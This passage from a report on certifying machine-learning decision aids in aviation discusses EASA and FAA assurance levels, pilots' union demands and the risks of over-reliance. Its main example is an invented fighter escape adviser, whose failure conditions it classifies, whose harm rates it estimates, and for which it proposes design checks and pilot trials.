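Both authorities want industry to agree on a standard for developing AI systems. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE is writing one, under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. The draft was open for consultation in 2025, according to the references in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026). *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) notes that EUROCAE still listed it as a draft on 2 October 2026, with a target date of 31 December.

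The standard could remove one of EASA's reasons for excluding levels A and B. EASA expects to draw on the committee's work when it decides how applicants can meet its objectives. But the standard is a process standard, so it would mainly help developers who already know which assurance level applies. A company could follow it fully and still build the turn adviser to level D if the safety assessment wrongly assumed that pilots would reject every bad turn.

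### What pilots ask for

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots' unions, wants people to remain "the sole decision-making authority". It told Halldale it would caution against rules that could be interpreted as giving AI even limited authority in safety-critical work. It also wants regulators to certify AI on aircraft to the same standards as any other system, and considers "black box" systems unsuitable because nobody can trace how they reach their outputs.

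The first of these demands would keep cockpit AI at Level 1. That protects the pilot's role, but it also gives developers a ready argument for a low hazard class. A union defending its members' authority and a company defending its worksheet can both say that the pilot decides everything, but that doesn't show that the pilot will notice a mistake.

The demand for equal standards supports the opposite conclusion. If regulators held a learned collision adviser to the standard of TCAS II, they would classify its wrong advice as hazardous even though the pilot flies the manoeuvre. ECA also warns that an AI system outside its intended operating conditions may offer "made-up solutions" without alerting the user. Such output closely fits the definition of misleading information.

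The two demands are compatible if pilots keep the final decision and assessors count that authority as a safeguard only when there is evidence that it is one. This would be stricter than either demand alone and would put more AI aids above EASA's limit, at least until the limit changes.

### Aids that prevent more accidents than they cause

Strict classification could keep out aids that would save lives. Suppose a certain kind of low flying leads to ten crashes per million hours. A turn adviser would prevent six of them, but its wrong advice would cause one new crash, so the total would fall to five. Yet one crash per million hours is a thousand times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition, so an assessor who looked only at the aid's failures would reject it.

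While EASA refuses AI items at level A or B, no amount of extra work would get a learned model approved if it needs one of those levels. The usual defense of strict classes is therefore much weaker for AI, though it is a good one for conventional software. Defenders say that a high class forbids nothing and only requires more careful development, which might produce an aid that prevents the six crashes without causing the seventh.

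A better reply is that the estimate of six prevented crashes assumes pilots will keep checking the chart as carefully as before. If they come to rely on the aid and check the chart less, they may miss hills they would previously have seen. Three extra crashes would raise the total from five to eight and eliminate most of the benefit. An applicant who wants credit for preventing accidents therefore has to measure reliance just as carefully as one who wants crew credit.

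The AI adviser's benefit also depends on what it is compared with. It may outperform a pilot with a paper chart but not one with a good terrain display. A display that only describes the problem may also do less harm when it is wrong, as in Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment. If a simpler aid could prevent five of the ten crashes without causing any new ones, the AI adviser's benefit would no longer justify its risk.

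These replies do not defeat the objection in every case. EASA accepts that some AI applications demonstrably improve safety, and that conventional methods could not achieve some of these improvements. Waiting for perfect evidence also leads to avoidable deaths if the aid works. In the first version of the example, each million hours of delay would result in five more crashes.

The "net safety benefit" idea in Proposed Issue 03 is a possible compromise. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, certification has traditionally given a system no credit for the lives it might save. Under EASA's proposal, an AI system that demonstrably makes operations safer could have its assurance level reduced by one. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions or take the system below a set minimum, and a special EASA board would judge each case.

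For an aid whose wrong advice is hazardous, this could mean level C instead of level B. The aid might then meet the limit in Issue 02, if EASA kept that limit and applied the reduction first. The reduction would not help the turn adviser, because its wrong advice is catastrophic.

The proposal also has the advantage of leaving the hazard class unchanged. The worksheet would still list the wrong advice as hazardous, and the board would record why it accepted less rigorous development. The FAA did something similar for TCAS II when it allowed a higher failure rate but kept the severity class. If the benefit later proved smaller than expected, the authority would know which decision to reverse. With undeserved crew credit, the worksheet would list the advice as "minor", and nobody would have a reason to look at it again.

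Applicants would still need evidence of the benefit before the aid enters normal service. EASA's proposal includes "shadow operations", in which a system runs during real flights to collect data. If pilots do not see the output, shadow operations can safely measure how often the advice is wrong, but not how often pilots would follow it. To measure that, applicants would need simulator trials in which pilots use the aid and some of its advice is wrong.

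## What happens when one combat decision aid is classified both ways?

The escape adviser, a decision aid for a single-seat fighter, is invented, as are all its figures here. When the aircraft's sensors detect an approaching missile, a learned model recommends a heading and an altitude that should put high ground between the aircraft and the missile. The recommendation appears on the head-up display, and the pilot flies the turn by hand.

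Suppose the fighter is flying at night, 150 metres above hilly ground, at 250 metres a second. A missile warning sounds and the adviser recommends a heading of 240 degrees at 600 metres above sea level. A ridge 750 metres high lies three kilometres away on that heading. A pilot who follows the advice will reach the ridge in about 12 seconds, well below its crest, and will probably not see it in the dark. The only other protection is a low-height warning, which sounds when the ground directly below gets too close and gives the pilot a last chance to pull up.

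Civil rules do not bind a fighter programme, but their severity classes and development assurance levels (DALs) show how much the classification method matters.

### Five failure conditions, classified twice

An assessor who classifies the aid by its nominal role reasons that it only advises and the pilot decides, so any failure takes up a little of the pilot's attention at most. An assessor who classifies it by effect considers what could credibly happen if the pilot responds as pilots can be expected to.

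| Failure condition | What happens | By nominal role | By effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced loss | A failure flag appears during the missile warning, and the pilot chooses an escape unaided | Minor (D) | Major (C) |
| Unannounced loss | The warning sounds, no advice appears, and the pilot waits for it | Minor (D) | Hazardous (B) |
| Obviously wrong advice | The display shows an altitude below sea level, and the pilot ignores it | Minor (D) | Major (C) |
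| Plausible wrong advice towards terrain | The pilot turns towards the ridge | Minor (D) | Catastrophic (A) |
| Late advice | The pilot follows a heading that was safe four seconds earlier | Minor (D) | Catastrophic (A) |

The worst row sets the level for the whole function, so the first assessor arrives at level D and the second at level A.

For announced loss, the best civil comparison is a cargo hold's fire protection system. The FAA says that any single failure that removes such protection should meet the criteria for a major failure condition. The adviser also protects against an outside danger, so major is a reasonable class. If the flag appears before the aircraft enters defended airspace, the pilot can change the route, so minor would be enough.

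Losing the aid without warning is worse than losing it with warning, because the pilot still expects advice. The aircraft covers 500 metres in two seconds of waiting, and the pilot then has to improvise a hurried escape close to the ground. A safety assessor may exclude the missile because the opponent fired it deliberately, but the hurried manoeuvre causes a large loss of safety margin even if the missile misses.

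Crew credit is justified for obviously wrong advice, because the row covers only errors that the pilot notices. But the assessor may put too many errors there. An altitude below sea level is obvious, but a heading straight towards the missile may not be, because the pilot may not know where the missile is.

For the terrain row, an assessor might propose hazardous instead of catastrophic because the low-height warning lets most pilots pull up. The FAA asks applicants who choose the hazardous class to show that the aircraft and crew can still keep the condition from becoming catastrophic. The applicant cannot show this if one in ten pilots who follow the advice hits the ridge.

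Late advice can be as dangerous as wrong advice. In four seconds the aircraft travels a kilometre, so a heading that led through a gap in the ridge may now lead into the rock beside it. As a simple remedy, the designer can have the display remove any recommendation more than half a second old and raise the failure flag, which turns late advice into an announced loss of advice.

Under the military standard, MIL-STD-882E, the terrain hazard is catastrophic either way, but the software gets criticality index 3 if the assessor classifies the adviser as influential and index 1 if semi-autonomous. The semi-autonomous category requires a predetermined action. If the squadron's procedure is "on a missile warning, fly the displayed heading", the response is predetermined even though the heading varies. The same procedure would also undermine any claim that pilots check the advice first.

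### Separating severity from probability

The chance that a pilot rejects wrong advice should be counted in the probability of a crash, not its severity. If most pilots reject the heading towards the ridge, there will be fewer crashes, but each will be just as severe.

Putting the pilot's judgement in the severity column gives it far too much weight. Changing the terrain row from catastrophic to minor raises the permitted rate from about 10^-9 to about 10^-3 per flight hour, a factor of a million. Pilots who rejected 99 out of 100 wrong recommendations would reduce the crash rate by only a factor of 100.

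A simple formula keeps the parts separate:

Rate of harm = rate of plausible wrong advice × chance that the pilot follows it × chance of no recovery

Suppose the adviser gives plausible but wrong advice that leads towards terrain 10^-5 times per hour of low flight in defended airspace, and one in ten pilots who follow it fails to recover. If pilots follow 1 per cent of this advice, the rate of harm is 10^-5 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 10^-8 per hour. If they follow 60 per cent, it is 6 × 10^-7. The limit for a hazardous failure condition is 10^-7, so the same software produces a tenth of the limit in the first case and six times the limit in the second. The FAA says a factor of three can still count as "on the order of" this limit, but a factor of six is beyond that range.

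An acceptance rate of 60 per cent is well within the range that experiments with pilots have found, but a rate of 1 per cent would be hard to demonstrate.

Even this comparison is too generous to the adviser. The only argument for the hazardous class was that most pilots would recover, and the formula then multiplies by the chance of no recovery, so it counts recovery twice. The assessor can either use the hazardous limit for the rate at which pilots turn towards the ridge, or use the catastrophic limit for the rate at which they hit it:

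| Wrong advice followed | Turns towards the ridge, against a limit of 10^-7 | Crashes, against a limit of 10^-9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10^-7, at the limit | 10^-8, 10 times too high |
| 60% | 6 × 10^-6, 60 times too high | 6 × 10^-7, 600 times too high |

This calculation would not satisfy the FAA, which does not consider it feasible to put probabilities on crew errors. It still helps show how much a safety argument depends on the pilot. The current design would meet the catastrophic limit only if pilots followed no more than one wrong recommendation in 1,000.

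### Why the inputs are uncertain

The choice of which flight hours to count can change the reported error rate. If low flight in defended airspace makes up 1 per cent of the fleet's flying, a programme that averaged over all its flights could report 10^-7 wrong recommendations per hour instead of 10^-5. The FAA rules out this averaging and says that a failure that matters only in certain phases of flight should meet the limit under those conditions. The agency also normally assigns a probability of 1 to conditions the aircraft is designed for, such as flight in cloud. By the same reasoning, the makers of a combat aid should not lower their estimate of its failure probability because war is rare.

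The three factors may also depend on each other, in which case multiplying their averages gives the wrong answer. Suppose the fighters spend 90 per cent of their low-flying hours over gentle hills and 10 per cent in mountains. In the mountains, the model makes more mistakes, pilots have less time to check its output, and there is less room to pull up.

| | Gentle hills | Mountains | Average over all hours |
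|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice per hour | 10^-6 | 9.1 × 10^-5 | 10^-5 |
| Chance that the pilot follows it | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.6 |
| Chance of no recovery | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| Crashes per hour | 2.9 × 10^-8 | 3.9 × 10^-5 | 3.9 × 10^-6 |

The averages are the same as before, so their product is still 6 × 10^-7. The true rate is more than six times higher, because nearly all crashes happen in the mountains, where all three factors are at their worst.

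Pilots can also come to rely on the model more as it improves. If engineers cut the rate of wrong advice to a tenth of its earlier level, but pilots went from accepting 6 per cent of that wrong advice to accepting 60 per cent, the crash rate would stay the same.

The chance of recovery is probably the least certain of the three. It depends on when the low-height warning sounds, how steeply the ridge rises, and whether the pilot is looking ahead or back for the missile. A pilot who accepted the heading without checking it is also less likely to suspect it afterwards.

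### From model error to a failure rate

The rate of wrong advice has to come from the developer, and for a learned model it is difficult to estimate. In its 2024 guidance, EASA gives an example of how an applicant could do it in nine steps. Applied to the escape adviser, they would be roughly as follows:

1. Describe the model's inputs and outputs exactly, along with the conventional software that processes them.
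2. List the ways the model can fail, such as recommending a path into terrain.
3. Choose a measure of error that reflects the hazard, and set a provisional threshold. The share of recommended paths that pass within 50 metres of the ground would be suitable.
4. Convert that measure into a probability for the failure.
5. Estimate how much worse the model could perform on situations it has never seen, and add a margin to allow for this.
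6. Recalculate the probability with the margin included.
7. Work out how the conventional software after the model changes the result, for example by blocking some of the unsafe paths.
8. Find the situations where errors are most frequent, and add protection or restrict the aid's use there.
9. Write the resulting safety requirements.

The choice in step 3 matters a great deal. Even if a model's headings are within two degrees of the ideal on average, a two-degree error could send the aircraft into a cliff instead of through a gap.

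Step 5 concerns what EASA calls the generalisation gap, the difference between the model's error on the data used to develop it and its error on new data. Suppose the adviser recommends an unsafe path in 2 of 100,000 development scenarios, and the engineers can show that the gap is at most 8 in 100,000. They should then assume up to 10 unsafe paths in 100,000, or one in 10,000. With one missile warning every ten hours, this gives the 10^-5 per hour in the formula.

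The engineers could also test the finished model on fresh scenarios. They would need about 30,000 independent scenarios with no unsafe path to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that at most one recommendation in 10,000 is unsafe. A simulator could run that many, but the result would apply only to situations like the simulated ones. Durand and colleagues recommend that a separate team keep the test data away from the developers, and that rare cases count in proportion to how often they occur in operation. Nobody knows those proportions for a future war, and an opponent who discovered the conditions in which the adviser performed badly would try to fight in them.

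EASA acknowledges some of these limits. The estimated errors are averages, so the overall error can be low even when the error in one valley is high. EASA also says that relating machine learning probabilities to safety analysis is challenging and needs further investigation. If the margin in step 5 makes the failure rate too high, EASA suggests constraining the training further or changing the system's architecture.

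EASA also asks applicants to list their sources of uncertainty and sort them into two kinds. More training data can't remove the first kind, such as random noise in the missile sensor, so the engineers have to allow for its effects in the safety assessment. Suitable data would reduce the second kind, such as ignorance of a new type of missile. Until the engineers have that data, the aircraft needs a way to detect situations outside the conditions the model was designed for, and the adviser should then show a failure flag instead of a guess. EASA warns that this detection is much harder for complex inputs such as images than for a few sensor readings.

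### Changing the design to earn a lower class or level

The most effective remedy for the escape adviser is an independent terrain check. Before the display shows a recommendation, conventional software compares the proposed path with a terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the software blocks it and raises the failure flag. The pilot then knows the advice is unavailable instead of seeing plausible wrong advice, which reduces the hazard from catastrophic to major.

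Suppose the check misses one unsafe path in 1,000. Even if the pilot follows every recommendation that reaches the display, the crash rate is 10^-5 × 10^-3 × 0.1, or 10^-9 per hour, which is the catastrophic limit. Unlike the argument about pilots, the check meets this limit without assuming that anyone notices the mistake.

This works only if the check and the model fail independently. Suppose that 5 per cent of the adviser's unsafe paths come from errors in a terrain map that the check also uses. The check will pass all of those, and the crash rate will be about 5 × 10^-8, fifty times the limit. The check therefore needs its own processor, its own source of position and its own map, compiled from a different survey. Engineers other than the model's developers should write the check's requirements. If an applicant can't show that a set of failures is independent, the FAA treats the set as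 a single failure, and no single failure may be catastrophic. A second learned model would be a poor check if both models had trained on the same data, because they would probably make similar mistakes. EASA asks applicants who duplicate a function to confirm that the errors of the two items are uncorrelated.

The check could also stop working without anyone noticing. When two failures would together be catastrophic and one of them is hidden, the FAA limits how long the hidden one may last. If the visible failure occurs 10^-5 times per hour, the probability that the hidden one is already present must not exceed 10^-4. If wrong advice is the visible failure and occurs at that rate, a check that breaks down once in 100,000 hours would need a test at least every ten hours. The FAA prefers automatic tests, such as one each time the system starts, to inspections by maintenance staff at long intervals.

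The check introduces a new failure, in which it blocks good advice. If it wrongly blocks one safe path in 50, the pilot loses a good escape after one missile warning in 50. A larger safety margin over the terrain makes this more frequent, particularly in narrow valleys, where every useful escape passes close to the ground.

With the check in place, the developer could propose level A for the check and level C for the learned model. That would keep the model within EASA's current limit for AI items, if the agency accepts protection outside the AI component as a reason for the lower level. Durand and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for an aircraft that finds the runway with a camera. In their design, conventional systems bound and monitor the output of the learned runway detector, and the paper's notional table rates a failure to detect the runway as only major.

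A second remedy is to show the pilot evidence that would reveal a wrong recommendation in time to reject it. Beside the heading, the head-up display could draw a side view of the ground along the proposed path, with the ridge rising above the planned altitude. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out three things that determine whether human error detection works: how detectable the errors are, how capable the person is of identifying them, and how effective the available interventions are. The side view makes the error easier to detect, but the pilot must also look at it and still have room to avoid the ridge. If pulling up takes four of the 12 seconds, the pilot, with a missile approaching, has about eight seconds to notice the ridge.

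The side view must use a different map and position source from the adviser's, or it will wrongly show clear ground in the same places. The side view also introduces two new failures. A false side view is misleading information in its own right and would make pilots more confident in a bad heading. Pilots who stop to study a correct one may begin a good escape too late. If checking takes two seconds, they fly another 500 metres before responding to each warning, nearly always to confirm advice that was right.

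This remedy relies on pilots, so it justifies a lower class only if a trial shows that they detect the errors. EASA similarly distinguishes acceptable reliance from over-reliance by whether the user can oversee the system. It says that systems that could create over-reliance are unacceptable in aviation, and it asks for tests to verify that users can perform this oversight. An adviser that gives pilots no usable evidence in the time available would have difficulty passing these tests.

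The programme could also limit where the adviser operates, for example by requiring every recommended altitude to be above the highest ground within ten kilometres. A wrong heading could then no longer send the aircraft into the ridge, so the terrain row would drop out of the catastrophic class. A component outside the adviser has to enforce the limit, using a separately prepared table of safe altitudes, because a limit written only in the flight manual would depend on the pilot remembering it under fire.

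The limit is dangerous in combat because climbing above the hills exposes the fighter to the missile the pilot is trying to avoid. Switching the adviser off in mountains would prevent that, but pilots who have come to depend on it would then have no help where escapes are hardest. If the switch-off is not clearly indicated, the loss of the adviser is also unannounced.

### Testing whether pilots catch the error

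A trial of the crew assumption should reproduce the conditions in which pilots come to trust the adviser. Suppose 60 fighter pilots use it in a simulator for several weeks, and each gets good advice on 40 missile warnings. Then, on a night sortie that looks like all the others, the adviser recommends the heading towards the ridge. The pilots have agreed to join a study of the adviser, but nobody has told them that any of its advice will be wrong.

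Each pilot should receive only one wrong recommendation. The researchers should choose it from the mistakes the model actually makes, which step 8 of EASA's example will have identified. All the pilots should receive their wrong recommendations within a few days of each other, before they can warn their colleagues. The researchers also need a comparison group that flies the same sortie without the adviser.

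A pilot's rejection of bad advice counts only if it comes within the eight seconds when there is still room to pull up. The same trial can also measure how many pilots recover after following the advice. Using one trial is better than taking the two figures from separate studies because it shows whether the pilots who accept bad advice are also the ones who recover late.

Even if all 60 pilots reject the advice, the true acceptance rate could be as high as about 5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With the other illustrative figures, that rate would lead to 5 × 10^-8 crashes per hour, fifty times the catastrophic limit. To show that the acceptance rate is no higher than one in 1,000, about 3,000 pilots would all have to reject the advice, and most air forces could not provide that many. A programme can use the trial to compare displays, but not to replace the terrain check.

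Simulators also leave out things that matter in combat, such as fear, fatigue after several missions and the strain of tight turns. These would probably make pilots check the adviser less, though some might be more suspicious of it with their lives at stake.

### Watching reliance in service

EASA asks applicants to decide before entry into service which data the aircraft will record. Applicants must also define measures, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods for checking whether the design assumptions still hold. EASA, quoted by Halldale, says its 2025 proposal would also require organisations to define measurable performance indicators and detect deviations. The examples in the 2024 guidance mostly concern the model and its operating conditions. But an assumption about how pilots respond is also a design assumption, so an assessor could treat it the same way.

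Response time is more informative than the share of recommendations that pilots follow. That share is of little use by itself because nearly all the advice is good, so careful and careless pilots would both follow nearly all of it. If pilots took two seconds to begin the turn in their first year with the adviser and half a second in their third, they have probably stopped looking at the side view. But they may have become faster at reading it, so a shorter time is a reason to investigate and doesn't prove over-reliance.

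The most direct measure is to plant errors in routine simulator training. Suppose the safety case assumes that pilots follow no more than 10 per cent of wrong recommendations. Each year, 40 pilots each receive one wrong recommendation without warning. Under a rule the programme sets in advance, the assessor must reopen the classification if eight or more pilots follow it. If the true rate is still 10 per cent, this will happen by chance in only about 4 per cent of years. If the rate has risen to 30 per cent, it will happen in more than 90 per cent of years.

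The correction depends on where the assessor used the assumption that pilots would catch the error. If the assumption lowered a row's severity class, the row should return to the class it would have if pilots followed the advice. If it affected only the probability, the severity stays the same, but the programme must recalculate the rate of harm and may find that the design no longer meets its limit. In either case, the programme needs an interim measure, such as restricting the adviser to higher altitudes until engineers add a check.

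Somebody must also have the authority to act on the trigger. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people study how the system behaves over many tasks and retrain or redesign it. The pilot can reject a heading, and the squadron commander can order more training, but neither can change the software. The results must therefore go to the manufacturer and the airworthiness authority as well as the squadron.

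### Would every display end up at level A?

Critics of this method could object that an assessor can connect almost any display to a crash. A slow clock might lead the pilot to misjudge the fuel, miss the tanker and crash in the sea. If every such chain counted, almost every display would need level A, and engineers would divert effort from escape advisers to clocks.

Classification by effect uses the worst credible outcome, not the worst imaginable one. The FAA says assessors need to consider aggravating circumstances in combination only if they expect them to occur together. The slow clock leads to a crash only if the pilot also ignores the fuel gauge and the low-fuel warning. For the escape adviser, low flight, darkness and a missile warning do occur together, because they are the conditions in which the pilot uses it.

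The same method gives very different results for other aids in the same fighter:

| Aid | What happens if the pilot follows a wrong output | Class by effect |
|---|---|---|
| Escape adviser, low over hills at night | The aircraft may hit the ground | Catastrophic |
| Fuel-saving altitude adviser | The aircraft burns more fuel, and the gauges show it | Minor, or perhaps major |
| Radio frequency adviser | Nobody answers, and the pilot tries another frequency | Minor |
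| Reminder of the next routine inspection | Nothing changes in flight | No safety effect |

The FAA already classifies cockpit displays by effect, and it rates misleading vertical speed or weather radar displays as only major. For a minor failure condition, it expects little more than the hazard assessment and a review to establish that the function is independent of others.

Even in the escape adviser, the terrain check might be the only part that needs level A, if the engineers can prove it is independent of the rest.

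The objection is right that some aids would move to a higher hazard class. A take-off performance calculator is now classified as minor at most. The assessor would instead start at catastrophic and lower the class only if the airline could show that its cross-checks catch badly wrong figures. Airlines would have to pay for that evidence, and some might return to paper tables, where crews can make arithmetic mistakes.
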